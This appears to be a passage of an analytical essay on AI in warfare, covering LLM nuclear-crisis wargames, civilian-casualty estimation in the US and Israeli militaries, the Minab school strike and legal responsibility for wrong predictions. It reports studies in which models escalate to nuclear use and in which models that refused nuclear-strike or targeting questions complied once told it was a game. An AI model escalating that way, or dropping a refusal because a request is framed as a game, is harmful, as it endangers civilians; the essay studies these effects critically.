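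The researchers scored each action by severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear use, so a country would need 30 de-escalating actions to offset one nuclear strike. All five models escalated at first, and none significantly de-escalated over the 14 days. In the scenario with no initial attack, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. GPT-4-Base, which had no safety training, used nuclear weapons in about 7% of its actions. One of its justifications was "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-3.5 used them in about 0.2% of its actions, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never did.

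These models are long out of date, and their behaviour was sensitive to small changes in the set-up. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated the scenario without an initial attack, using one small model from the company Mistral, which had an average score of 6.37. Reducing the randomness of its answers to almost nothing lowered the score to 3.33. With the randomness unchanged, adding fewer than 50 words that told the model to think about de-escalation lowered the score to 2.76 and eliminated nuclear strikes.

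Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. In their experiment, adding 50 words more than halved escalation, which is encouraging for a staff that wants restraint. But a different 50 words could probably increase escalation, and a leader who wants a particular answer could choose which words to add. The experiment also did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their goals, so it cannot show that the calmer advice was better.

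*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in more detail. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 actions to choose from, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

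In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, meaning one on the enemy's homeland. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases resulted from a rule that occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, to represent accidents and unauthorised actions. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other, and the rule turned both choices into all-out war. At least one such accident happened in 86% of the games, and the opponent could not tell it from a deliberate attack.

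Deadlines seemed to have a large effect. In games without one, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models. In games with a deadline, it always used them and won 75% of the games. Payne suggests that safety training had set a high threshold for escalation, but that the prospect of certain defeat could push the model past it. But the deadlines came with different stories, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the rest of the scenario. Some scenarios also contained part of the reasoning that the models went on to give. In one, the models read that "this opportunity may not come again" and then argued for acting before it was too late.

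### Why do the models escalate?

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) argue that nobody knows what causes AI escalation. The two analysts, from the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, ran three small wargames in which AI players led two nuclear powers with a border dispute. In the first, neither side had a set goal, and they staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, one side, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons, and both sides still avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, the analysts told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

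| | Rivera and colleagues | Payne | League and Dawson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 150 | 21 | Three set-ups, a few runs each |
| Moves | Menu of 27 | Menu of 30 | Players wrote their own |
| Goals | In each country's description | In the scenarios | None, until Red got one in the third game |
| Nuclear use | None to 0.2% of actions; 7% without safety training | 95% of games | Only in the third game |

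League and Dawson suspect that escalation comes from the goals a game sets, while Payne looks for the cause in the models. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, look for it in the training text. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on adversaries believing them, and their private doubts rarely appear in the training data.

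These explanations are compatible. A model might have learned aggressive strategies from its training text and use them only when a game gives it something to win. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying whether the players have set goals and whether they choose from a menu. Their own games differed from Payne's in both respects, so they cannot tell which difference mattered. If escalation appeared only with set goals, the earlier results would reflect the game design more than the models.

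Other results also suggest that framing matters. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland. All eight models escalated more when their instructions emphasised coercion, while emphasising law and self-determination strongly reduced escalation. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part once the researchers called it a move in an academic game. Terrill (2026), in *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds*, reports similar results from testers at the company Vals AI. About half of commercial models named military targets as soon as they were asked, and almost all did so if told it was for a game.

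Some simulations have had calmer results. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes simulations in which nuclear strikes usually stayed limited and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses or hard bargaining. No single escalation rate therefore applies to language models in general, and leaders should not treat the rate from one game as the chance of war in a real crisis.

### How the same bias could enter a forecast

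Panda and Reddie argue that these games provide data about language models but little evidence of how people would fight a nuclear war. The games also do not test learned world models. But a planner that has to predict an enemy might use a language model to play that enemy, and any bias in the model's play would then bias the forecast. If a staff treated Payne's games as rollouts, it would estimate a 95% chance of nuclear use, well above the 80% threshold in the first-strike example.

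More runs would only repeat a model's systematic error, which League and Dawson compare to a butcher's thumb on a scale. In a set of Napoleonic wargames they ran, the model playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A staff could take that consistency as a sign that the prediction was reliable, when the model may only have been repeating what France did historically.

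A world model can also be biased toward underestimating how far an enemy will escalate. The models in Payne's games often forecast each other's moves well, but they made some of their worst errors near a deadline. In one game, Claude was close to victory with two turns left and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakness. Claude forecast a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic strike and won. A world model trained on GPT-5.2's earlier turns could have made the same mistake, because those turns contained no example of how GPT-5.2 behaved when it was about to lose. Such an error would encourage a leader to keep pushing in the belief that the enemy will give way.

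A learned world model could become biased towards war through its training data, even if that data included no writing on strategy. Military exercises are an attractive source of data because they provide clear records of orders and results, but their organisers usually need a battle to happen. In Millennium Challenge, Red's offers to negotiate could not succeed. A model trained on many such exercises might learn to predict that offers to negotiate always fail and that crises end in fighting. Nobody appears to have published a test of a learned world model for this bias.

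### Could better forecasts prevent wars?

Many wars begin because at least one side expects too much from them. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100, and a war would do each of them damage worth 20. The attacker believes it has an 80% chance of winning, so it expects 60 from a war and will not settle for less. The defender believes its own chance is 70%, so it expects 50 from a war and will give up no more than the other 50, which is too little for the attacker. If both accepted an accurate forecast that the chances were even, each would expect only 30 from fighting, and any settlement that gave the attacker between 30 and 70 would be better for both.

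Simulations have also changed minds about nuclear war. Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame with human players, ended with a nuclear exchange and a ruined world. According to European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025), the result shook the players and helped to turn US policy against the belief that leaders could control a nuclear war once it had begun. The game was useful because it made the players question a plan they had taken for granted, and it did not have to predict a real war to do that. AI could make such exercises cheaper and let staffs repeat them with many kinds of opponent. Payne sees this as a good use of language models once researchers know how the models play differently from people.

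Better forecasting would probably help most with a plan like Russia's attack on Kyiv. A simulation in which Ukraine fought back would have shown that Russia had no fallback plan, even without predicting how hard Ukraine would fight. Russia's leaders would still have had to ask for that simulation and accept an unwelcome result. In 2002, Joint Forces Command got an unwelcome result from a war game, in which no one died, and the game's controllers overruled it.

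Preventing a war through a shared forecast is harder still, because both sides have to believe the forecast. A convincing one would depend on secret data about weapons, readiness and plans, and revealing those data could help the enemy win. A government could publish the forecast without the data, but its opponent would have good reason to suspect that someone had tuned the assumptions.

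## Can a machine's forecast of civilian harm satisfy the laws of war?

The laws of war require attackers to make predictions. Before ordering a strike, a commander has to estimate how many civilians it may kill and what it will achieve, then decide whether the expected gain justifies the expected harm. Armed forces use tables and software to estimate the civilian deaths. The law permits this, but it also requires steps that a casualty estimate does not include.

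### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The main rules are in the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), usually called Additional Protocol I. *Distinction* means telling civilians from fighters and civilian objects from military ones, and attacking only fighters and military objects. When it is unclear whether a school is serving a military purpose, Article 52 requires the attacker to presume that it is not.

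*Proportionality* applies once the target is military. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack "which may be expected to cause" civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 requires an attacker to take *precautions* to spare civilians. These include doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm would be excessive. If several targets offer a similar advantage, the attacker has to choose the one that endangers civilians least.

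The words "expected" and "anticipated" make proportionality a judgement about forecasts. A commander who had good reason to think a warehouse was empty has not necessarily broken the rule if ten people were hiding inside, but one who expects fifty civilian deaths for a trivial gain has broken it even if the bomb fails to explode. Queguiner, writing in the Red Cross's law journal, explains that the rules on precautions use flexible wording because mistakes are inevitable, but still set clear standards of conduct. Article 57 places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack" and does not prescribe how they should calculate, so they may use software, but they still have to take the other feasible precautions.

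More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, including Britain, China, Russia and Ukraine, but the United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it. States outside the treaty are still bound by customary law, which develops from what states do in the belief that the law requires it. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), customary rules on the conduct of hostilities exist alongside the Protocol and cover civil wars as well as wars between states. Diakonia's *IHL principle of precautions in attack* notes that the ICRC's study of customary law includes the duty to take precautions. The United States and Israel accept a duty to take feasible precautions, but Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* points out that their definitions omit the treaty's word "all" before "feasible precautions" and its duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians.

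### How the US military estimates civilian casualties

A *collateral damage estimate* is a forecast, made before an attack, of harm to civilians and civilian objects. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) describes the American method in detail. A July 2024 edition replaced it. A course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) allots five days to teaching analysts the method.

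The method has five levels. At the first level, the analyst confirms that someone has positively identified the target and outlines it on an image. The analyst then draws a zone around it wide enough to contain the effects of almost any conventional American weapon. If the zone contains nothing civilian, and the target itself has no civilian use and poses no toxic or environmental hazard, the estimate is "low" and the analysis can stop.

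Otherwise, the analyst moves up a level and tries a smaller zone for a particular kind of weapon. Up to the third level, the zone ends where a person standing in the open would have less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. The fourth level assumes that civilians are indoors. For guided bombs, it also requires a delayed fuze, so that the bomb explodes underground or inside the target and the ground or walls absorb its fragments. If civilian buildings are still within the zone, the fifth level estimates the number of casualties:

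$$C = \sum_i A_i \, f_i \, \frac{d_i}{1000} \, k_i$$

Here $A_i$ is the floor area of building $i$ in square feet, $f_i$ is the fraction of it inside the zone, and $d_i$ is the number of people per 1,000 square feet, taken from a table for that region, building type and time of day. The casualty factor $k_i$ can only be 1 or 0.25. For a guided bomb that explodes underground, it is 1 if the building reaches into the inner half of the zone and 0.25 if it reaches only the outer half.

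Suppose an enemy command post stands beside a block of flats with 12,000 square feet of floor space. The table lists five people per 1,000 square feet at night and one by day. A large bomb's zone would cover half the block, and the inner half of the zone would reach it. Only the outer half of a small bomb's zone would reach the block, covering a quarter of it.

| | Night | Day |
|---|---|---|
| Large bomb | 30 casualties | 6 casualties |
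| Small bomb | 3.75 casualties | 0.75 casualties |

In the 2015 method, the staff then compared the estimate with a *non-combatant casualty cutoff value*, a number set for each operation. If the estimate exceeded that number, a more senior authority had to make the decision. The value determined who could approve a strike but was not a test of whether the strike was lawful.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn against presenting the result as a precise "casualty count". The method assumes that weapons work as designed. It leaves out further explosions that the strike sets off, such as in a hidden ammunition store. It also leaves out people whose presence nobody can predict, such as passers-by and passengers in cars. Unless someone updates it, the estimate also omits a family that arrives at the flats after the analyst has finished.

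The method also mostly omits effects on water, power and hospitals. It calls for separate analysis of floods, toxic clouds and some other environmental hazards, but its casualty formula counts only people inside the zone. If a strike on a power station cuts power to a hospital five kilometres away and patients die a week later, the formula does not count them.

The formula also leaves out people inside the target unless the target has a civilian use or the analyst knows of human shields there. If a database lists a school as a barracks, the estimate does not include the pupils. This matters because most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

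### Do the estimates match the deaths?

To check the estimates, an investigator needs to know how many civilians the staff expected each strike to harm and how many it did harm. Little public evidence includes both. According to Defense Daily, the Pentagon calls its process rigorous and says it routinely updates the method with analysis of past strikes. Another Defense Daily article quotes a proposal to recalibrate the process if it systematically underestimates casualties. Correcting overestimates would give commanders more freedom to act, according to the same passage. The proposed check is sensible, but the proposal does not include an error rate.

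A useful check would measure *calibration*, or how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. For casualty numbers, the equivalent is to compare predicted and actual totals. If a staff predicts two casualties for each of 100 strikes, investigators should find about 200 in all. The check must include strikes with an estimate of zero. Suppose a staff predicts no casualties for each of 1,000 strikes. If 999 of them cause none but one hits a school and kills 165 people, the forecasts miss all 165 deaths even though 99.9% of them are correct.

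Counting civilian deaths is also difficult. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an American strike on a vehicle in the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019, after image-recognition software from the Pentagon's Project Maven had detected it. A survivor who lost an arm said that he and two friends, both killed, were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. A forecast of zero civilian casualties would count as correct if a developer checked it against the military's record.

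Shabibi also examines American strikes in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, and finds no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. Harm rose after Maven's introduction, but this is weak evidence that the software caused the increase, because the United States had loosened its rules for strikes there earlier in 2017. In addition, the software was detecting possible targets, not forecasting casualties.

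### Israel's model of civilian presence in Gaza

Israel's army used a statistical model to estimate how many civilians were in the buildings it planned to bomb. According to Just Security, the army divided Gaza into 620 sectors, each several city blocks in size, and compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each with pre-war levels. If the signals suggested that half of a sector's people had left, officers would count a building that normally housed ten people as housing five. The army did not usually watch the building to check the estimate.

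This model represents where people are but doesn't predict what an attack would do. No public evidence shows that it was a learned world model.

Several of the model's assumptions were doubtful. Phones disconnect when the power or the network fails, which happened often in Gaza, and young children may not carry one. Some population figures that the army published online, apparently by mistake, matched a census from ten years earlier. People also crowd together in wartime. Suppose ten buildings each housed ten people before the war and half of the 100 residents have left. If the remaining 50 are all sheltering in the building with the strongest basement, the model would get the total right but predict five people in each building, when nine are empty and one holds 50.

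The army was also accepting more civilian deaths. On 7 October 2023, hours after Hamas attacked Israel, the army's leadership issued an order that let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 people in each airstrike, according to *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. Officers could previously risk up to five civilians, and on rare occasions ten, according to the Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation.

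The army also removed a limit on how many civilians its strikes could endanger each day, according to Mackenzie's summary for Reuters. Without that limit, 100 strikes that each endangered 20 people could endanger 2,000 in a day and still be within the rules. A few times, commanders approved strikes that they knew would endanger as many as 100 civilians. The army began tightening the rules in November 2023, partly by halving the number of civilians it would risk in attacks on low-level targets, but the rules remained far looser than before the war. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* recounts that the monitoring group documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people.

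The Israeli army acknowledged changing its rules of engagement. It maintains in The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct 7* that its methods followed the law, and notes that Hamas places itself among civilians. Hamas's conduct can make precautions harder, but Israel still has a duty to take those that are feasible.

Just Security argues that Israel's use of the model broke that duty. Drones and cameras could observe almost any building in Gaza within minutes, so the army usually had a feasible way to check. It also rarely counted the civilians it had killed, even when it reviewed a strike, so it could not tell how accurate the model was. The article concedes that the army may have been unable to get better information in some cases, particularly early in the war. But that would justify relying on the model only for those strikes.

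### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, a missile strike hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. Michigan Public (2026) reports that at least 165 civilians died, while Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports more than 170 dead, most of them pupils.

A preliminary American inquiry found that the military had used target coordinates based on outdated data, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that the site had changed but the intelligence record did not reflect the change.

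CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, reports that American intelligence had identified the site as a military facility years earlier, and that commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military database.

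Pentagon investigators also blamed excessive reliance on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software. Some staff at Central Command, the headquarters running the campaign, had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information about targets. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. Staff may have relied on a check that Palantir never promised.

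Maven helped to identify priority targets and choose weapons, according to Klare. There is no public evidence that Maven used a learned world model to forecast this strike's effects. A better forecast of the blast would not have helped if it started from a record that listed the school as a military site. Software that compared the old record with recent images might have helped, without needing to predict anything.

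As another safeguard, the 2015 American instruction required an analyst without an image less than 90 days old to tell the commander about the added risk. If the current edition keeps that rule, either the staff had a recent image and missed the school, or an analyst should have warned the commander.

There may have been little time for such checks once the campaign began. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Re-examining each target for an hour would have taken 1,000 hours of work. Staff could have done much of that before the war, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Central Command did review its targets in advance. But it is unclear whether the review included "target vetting", an optional check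 on the accuracy of the intelligence.

The Pentagon had also cut staff who worked to prevent civilian harm. ProPublica reports that it dissolved its civilian protection mission the year before the war, and the unreleased Pentagon review lists the reduced staffing among the causes, according to International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026).

The official inquiry has moved slowly. The military opened a formal investigation in March, and on 19 May the head of Central Command told lawmakers that it was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In July, lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). Three days later, CNN reported that leaders had not ordered an intelligence review that is standard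 in such cases (*US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, 2026). In October, the Pentagon was holding back a nearly finished report until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which relays reporting by Bloomberg. The Pentagon had still not released the report by 26 November, so what the public knows of its findings comes from leaks.

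On that account, the attacker at Minab failed mainly in distinction and in its duty to verify the target. Proportionality applies only once an attacker has a military target. Whether anyone committed a crime is a separate question.

### Finding a less harmful attack

Better predictions could spare civilians by showing commanders options they would otherwise miss. In the command post example, the estimate falls from 30 casualties to less than one if the attacker uses the small bomb by day. The direction of attack can matter too. The Joint Chiefs of Staff report that most of a bomb's lethal fragments fly forwards, so an aircraft that approaches parallel to the flats endangers fewer people than one that approaches head-on. Software could compare hundreds of combinations of weapon, fuze, angle and hour in the time a staff now takes to compare a few.

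Article 57 would then require the attacker to take those results into account. A commander who knows that the small bomb would destroy the post by day needs a military reason to use the large one at night. The reason might be to stop orders that the post will send before morning. Which precautions are feasible depends on what an attacker can practically do, so an army with good forecasting software could be required to take precautions that an army without it could not take.

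A learned world model could in principle predict how civilians respond to the attack itself, which the American formula leaves out. A warning may empty the flats or send families into the street where the bomb's fragments will fall. A first explosion may bring neighbours running to help just before a second bomb lands. To learn this, a model would need records of what people did before and after many strikes, and such records are unlikely to be good where armies rarely count the dead.

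Better estimates of civilian harm may change decisions about whether to strike. In 2002, an Israeli strike killed the Hamas leader Salah Shehadeh and 14 bystanders. Just Security reports that a government commission later concluded that Israel might not have carried out the attack if it had put enough resources into examining the expected harm.

The Just Security article also supports a possible role for statistical models, citing an example from the Second World War. Allied mathematicians used serial numbers from captured German tanks to estimate production at 246 tanks a month. Traditional intelligence put it at 1,400, and German records later showed 245. This example supports using statistics, but it gives little support to the Gaza model, because the mathematicians needed only a total, whereas an officer about to bomb a building needs to know who is inside. The article proposes checking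 each prediction against surveillance before a strike and against a count of the dead afterwards, then using the errors to improve the model.

When a staff searches through many options, however, the one with the lowest estimated harm will often be one whose harm the model has underestimated. This effect is called the optimiser's curse. The staff should therefore check the estimate with a separate model before relying on it.

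### What a casualty estimate leaves undecided

Two strikes can have the same average forecast of civilian deaths even if one of them could kill far more people. Suppose an enemy fighter is in one of the ten Gaza buildings described earlier, and a strike would kill everyone inside. Nobody has watched the building, so there is a 90% chance that it holds no civilians and a 10% chance that it is the shelter with 50. A second fighter is in a house elsewhere that a drone has watched all day, and five civilians are inside. If a strike there would also kill everyone, the average forecast is five civilian deaths in both cases.

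| | Watched house | Unwatched building |
|---|---|---|
| Average civilian deaths | 5 | 5 |
| Most likely civilian deaths | 5 | 0 |
| Worst case | 5 | 50 |

Software that reports only the average would show the two strikes as equally harmful, and both would fall below a limit of 20. The treaty prohibits excessive harm that "may be expected", but does not specify which row of the table that means. If the two fighters are equally important, a commander could reasonably refuse the second strike because of the one-in-ten chance of killing 50 people.

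The uncertainty about the unwatched building also comes from missing information rather than chance, and a few minutes of drone footage could resolve it. If getting that footage is feasible, the duty to take precautions requires it, whatever the average forecast harm. An officer who saw the full range of forecast outcomes would know why the building was worth checking.

Numerical limits have a similar weakness, because a busy officer can treat a limit of 20 as permission to kill 19. Proportionality depends on the advantage expected from the particular attack, so a strike expected to kill three civilians may be unlawful if it achieves almost nothing, and one expected to kill 20 may be lawful if it prevents a massacre. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, quoted in Defense Daily, defends the American cutoff values because they force commanders to discuss which civilian casualties are acceptable.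 Her argument is persuasive as long as commanders have that discussion. The Pentagon dropped the cutoffs from its doctrine in 2018 and maintains that its estimation process is rigorous enough without them.

No model can determine how many civilian deaths a military advantage justifies. To weigh the two, planning software would need a number like $\lambda$ in the convoy example, which set the value of a truck in tonnes of supplies, and the law does not provide one. Developers who build such a number into the software make part of the legal judgement in advance, without knowing what the attack is for.

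The military advantage is also a forecast, and often a less reliable one. Analysts can test how far fragments fly, but not whether killing a particular commander will weaken an army or just lead to a deputy taking over. Steven Feldstein, a former American official quoted by O'Connor, argues that targeting systems in the Iran war were used mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and did not address whether more strikes would bring victory. If leaders overestimate what each strike will achieve, they can accept too many civilian deaths even when the casualty estimates are accurate.

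## Who is responsible when a wrong prediction kills?

Suppose that in January a world model predicts a 97% chance that a workshop at the edge of a town will contain an enemy unit's rockets and no people at three o'clock. The planner ranks a strike at that hour first on its list, and the commander approves it. But the unit has moved its rockets, and families have moved into the workshop to escape the cold. The strike kills sixteen people. This example is invented, since no such strike is publicly known.

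Five groups of people contributed to the strike:

| Who | What they did | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Data team | Filmed the town in summer, when people sat outdoors | They had no winter footage, and reported this |
| Company engineers | Trained a model that learned to treat a quiet yard as a sign of an empty building | It did well in tests, all on summer footage |
| Programme office | Chose an objective that penalises delay, so the planner rarely waits for a second drone to look | Officers had complained about slow approvals |
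| General | Approved the model for use all year | A two-page summary that left out the missing winter footage |
| Commander | Ordered the strike after 20 seconds | "97% empty", at the top of a ranked list |

None of them meant to kill civilians, and each can point to someone else.

### Criminal liability

The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, normally requires a person to have acted "with intent and knowledge" (quoted in the law article *War Torts*). The most likely charge here would be intentionally attacking civilians, but the commander sincerely believed there were none in the building. *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, 2022) explains that intent can also cover someone who is practically certain that civilians will be hit, but a 3% chance of error is far below practical certainty.

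The answer is less clear if the commander knew the risk was high. If the screen had shown 60% and the commander had struck without sending a drone to look, that would probably be reckless. According to Bo, lawyers have read "wilfully" in Additional Protocol I as including recklessness, but the Rome Statute excludes it. The International Criminal Court kept to the strict reading in its case against Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, according to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025). The commander could therefore be convicted in a national court that applies the Protocol's standard but acquitted at the International Criminal Court.

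Failing to check the building may break the duty to take precautions, but Bo points out that neither treaty makes a breach of that duty a war crime in itself. Failing to stop an attack is also hard to prosecute. An officer might see a child in the doorway while the bomb is falling and do nothing to divert it. Most national laws can treat that omission as equivalent to an act if the officer had a duty to intervene. But the drafters of the Rome Statute deleted a provision on omissions, and scholars disagree about what the deletion means. The officer must also have been able to intervene, which depends on whether the engineers built a way to divert the bomb.

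Lowering the standard of intent might not help much. An earlier article by Bo, summarised in the Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, found that in most cases where people and machines choose targets together, even the weaker forms of intent would be missing. One reason is that automation changes what the operator perceives, so a commander who reads "97% empty" may never consider the 3% chance that people are present.

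The data team and the engineers are even less likely to have committed a war crime, since they neither chose the target nor knew about the strike. If the company hid the lack of winter footage to win a contract, that might be fraud, but it alone would not make the deaths a war crime.

*Command responsibility* makes superiors liable for crimes that their forces commit, if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. It normally requires an underlying crime. Rethinking SLIC, a legal research website, notes that a robot cannot form the guilty mind that such a crime requires. Here a person carried out the attack, but because of a sincere mistake, so the general is probably not liable either. The general would be more likely to be liable if officers had been knowingly bombing occupied buildings and the general had let them continue.

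### Claims against the state and the supplier

A state can be responsible for what its armed forces do even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that AI does not change this, because a commander still has to authorise the use of the weapon and the commander acts for the state.

The state must also have broken a rule, and an honest mistake may not count as a breach. Pacholska imagines villagers who flee an attack at night, carrying machetes for protection, and approach a military base. An automated defence system flags them as a threat, sentries confirm it, and the commander gives the order to fire. Some scholars think that attacking civilians breaks the principle of distinction whatever the attacker believed. Others think that a reasonable mistake is a defence, and the few rulings on the question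 tend to support them, including one in 2005 by the commission that settled claims from the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia. Compensation payments don't settle the question, because states often pay without admitting liability, even for obvious violations.

In the workshop case, the families' best argument would be that the mistake was unreasonable, because the army had tested the model only in summer but used it in winter, and nobody sent a second drone. That argument concerns the duty to take precautions and doesn't depend on what the commander believed. But governments, not bereaved families, usually bring claims under the law of state responsibility.

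Suing the company is another possibility, and it recently became easier in the United States. A suicide bomber wounded Winston Hencely, an American soldier, at a base in Afghanistan in 2016. The bomber worked for Fluor, a military contractor, and Hencely sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat Zone Are Not Preempted*). On 22 April 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that federal law did not block the claim (Miller & Chevalier, *Supreme Court Further Exposes Military Contractors to State Tort Liability*).

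Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Hencely v. Fluor Corp., et al* explains that a contractor still has a defence if the government directed it to do exactly what the victim complains about. In the workshop case, the programme office asked for the penalty on delay, so the company could probably use that defence against a complaint about the penalty. If the contract required winter tests and the company skipped them, its position would be closer to Fluor's. But the ruling is a weak precedent for the families, because it concerned an American soldier and the supervision of an employee, while they are foreign civilians who would have to prove that a faulty model caused the deaths.

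### The responsibility gap

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a *responsibility gap*. The makers cannot fully predict what such a machine will do, so it seems unfair to blame them, and nobody else has enough control over it to be blamed instead. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. If such a weapon commits an atrocity, its programmers may have warned that it could behave unexpectedly, the officer who sent it did not choose the victims, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that using these weapons would be unethical, because fighting a war justly requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

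A person ordered the workshop strike with the help of decision support, but the gap can still appear in criminal law. In *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, Jain (2021) describes the gap as arising when either an algorithm or "a human relying on an algorithm" carries out the act, because in both cases nobody has the guilty mind that the crime requires.

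Pacholska replies that a gap exists but that AI did not create it. If a human informant had sincerely reported that the workshop held only rockets, the commander would have made the same mistake and the families would face the same legal difficulties. This is a good reply to the claim that machines make the law unworkable, but it doesn't help the families.

Another reply is that people can be responsible for taking a risk even if they could not foresee the particular error. Nobody predicted that the model would mistake a shelter for a rocket store. But the general could have asked whether the model had been tested in winter, and the company should have said that it had not. On this view, which seems right, there is plenty of moral responsibility for the sixteen deaths, but it is mostly for carelessness, which the Rome Statute does not punish.

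Large numbers of strikes also make it harder to plead ignorance. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, gives the illustration of a human process that finds a hundred lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds fifty a day. If 3% of the forecasts are wrong, the human process leads to three wrong strikes a year and the AI system to more than 500. After 20 days and 1,000 strikes, the chance that every forecast was right is

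$$0.97^{1000} \approx 6 \times 10^{-14}$$

A commander who approved all the attacks would be practically certain that some had hit the wrong people, without knowing which ones. This may not be enough for a conviction, because a prosecutor would normally have to prove what the commander knew about a particular attack. But it is hard to call the deaths an unforeseeable accident.

### Blaming the nearest person

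The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries about the opposite problem, in which the wrong person is blamed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for cases where the human closest to an accident absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected.

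The commander in the example is in a similar position. Even if the army cannot convict anyone of a war crime, it can end the commander's career for taking only 20 seconds to approve a strike, while the general keeps the model in service and the company keeps its contract.

Operators may also try to blame the machine. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues) describes "moral buffering", in which people defer to a system partly because it makes them feel less guilty if things go wrong. A commander who does this is partly to blame, and more so if a careful person in the same position could have noticed the error.

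### Do people follow wrong advice?

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice, and *algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject it even when it is good. Experiments have found both, but none of them used a learned world model.

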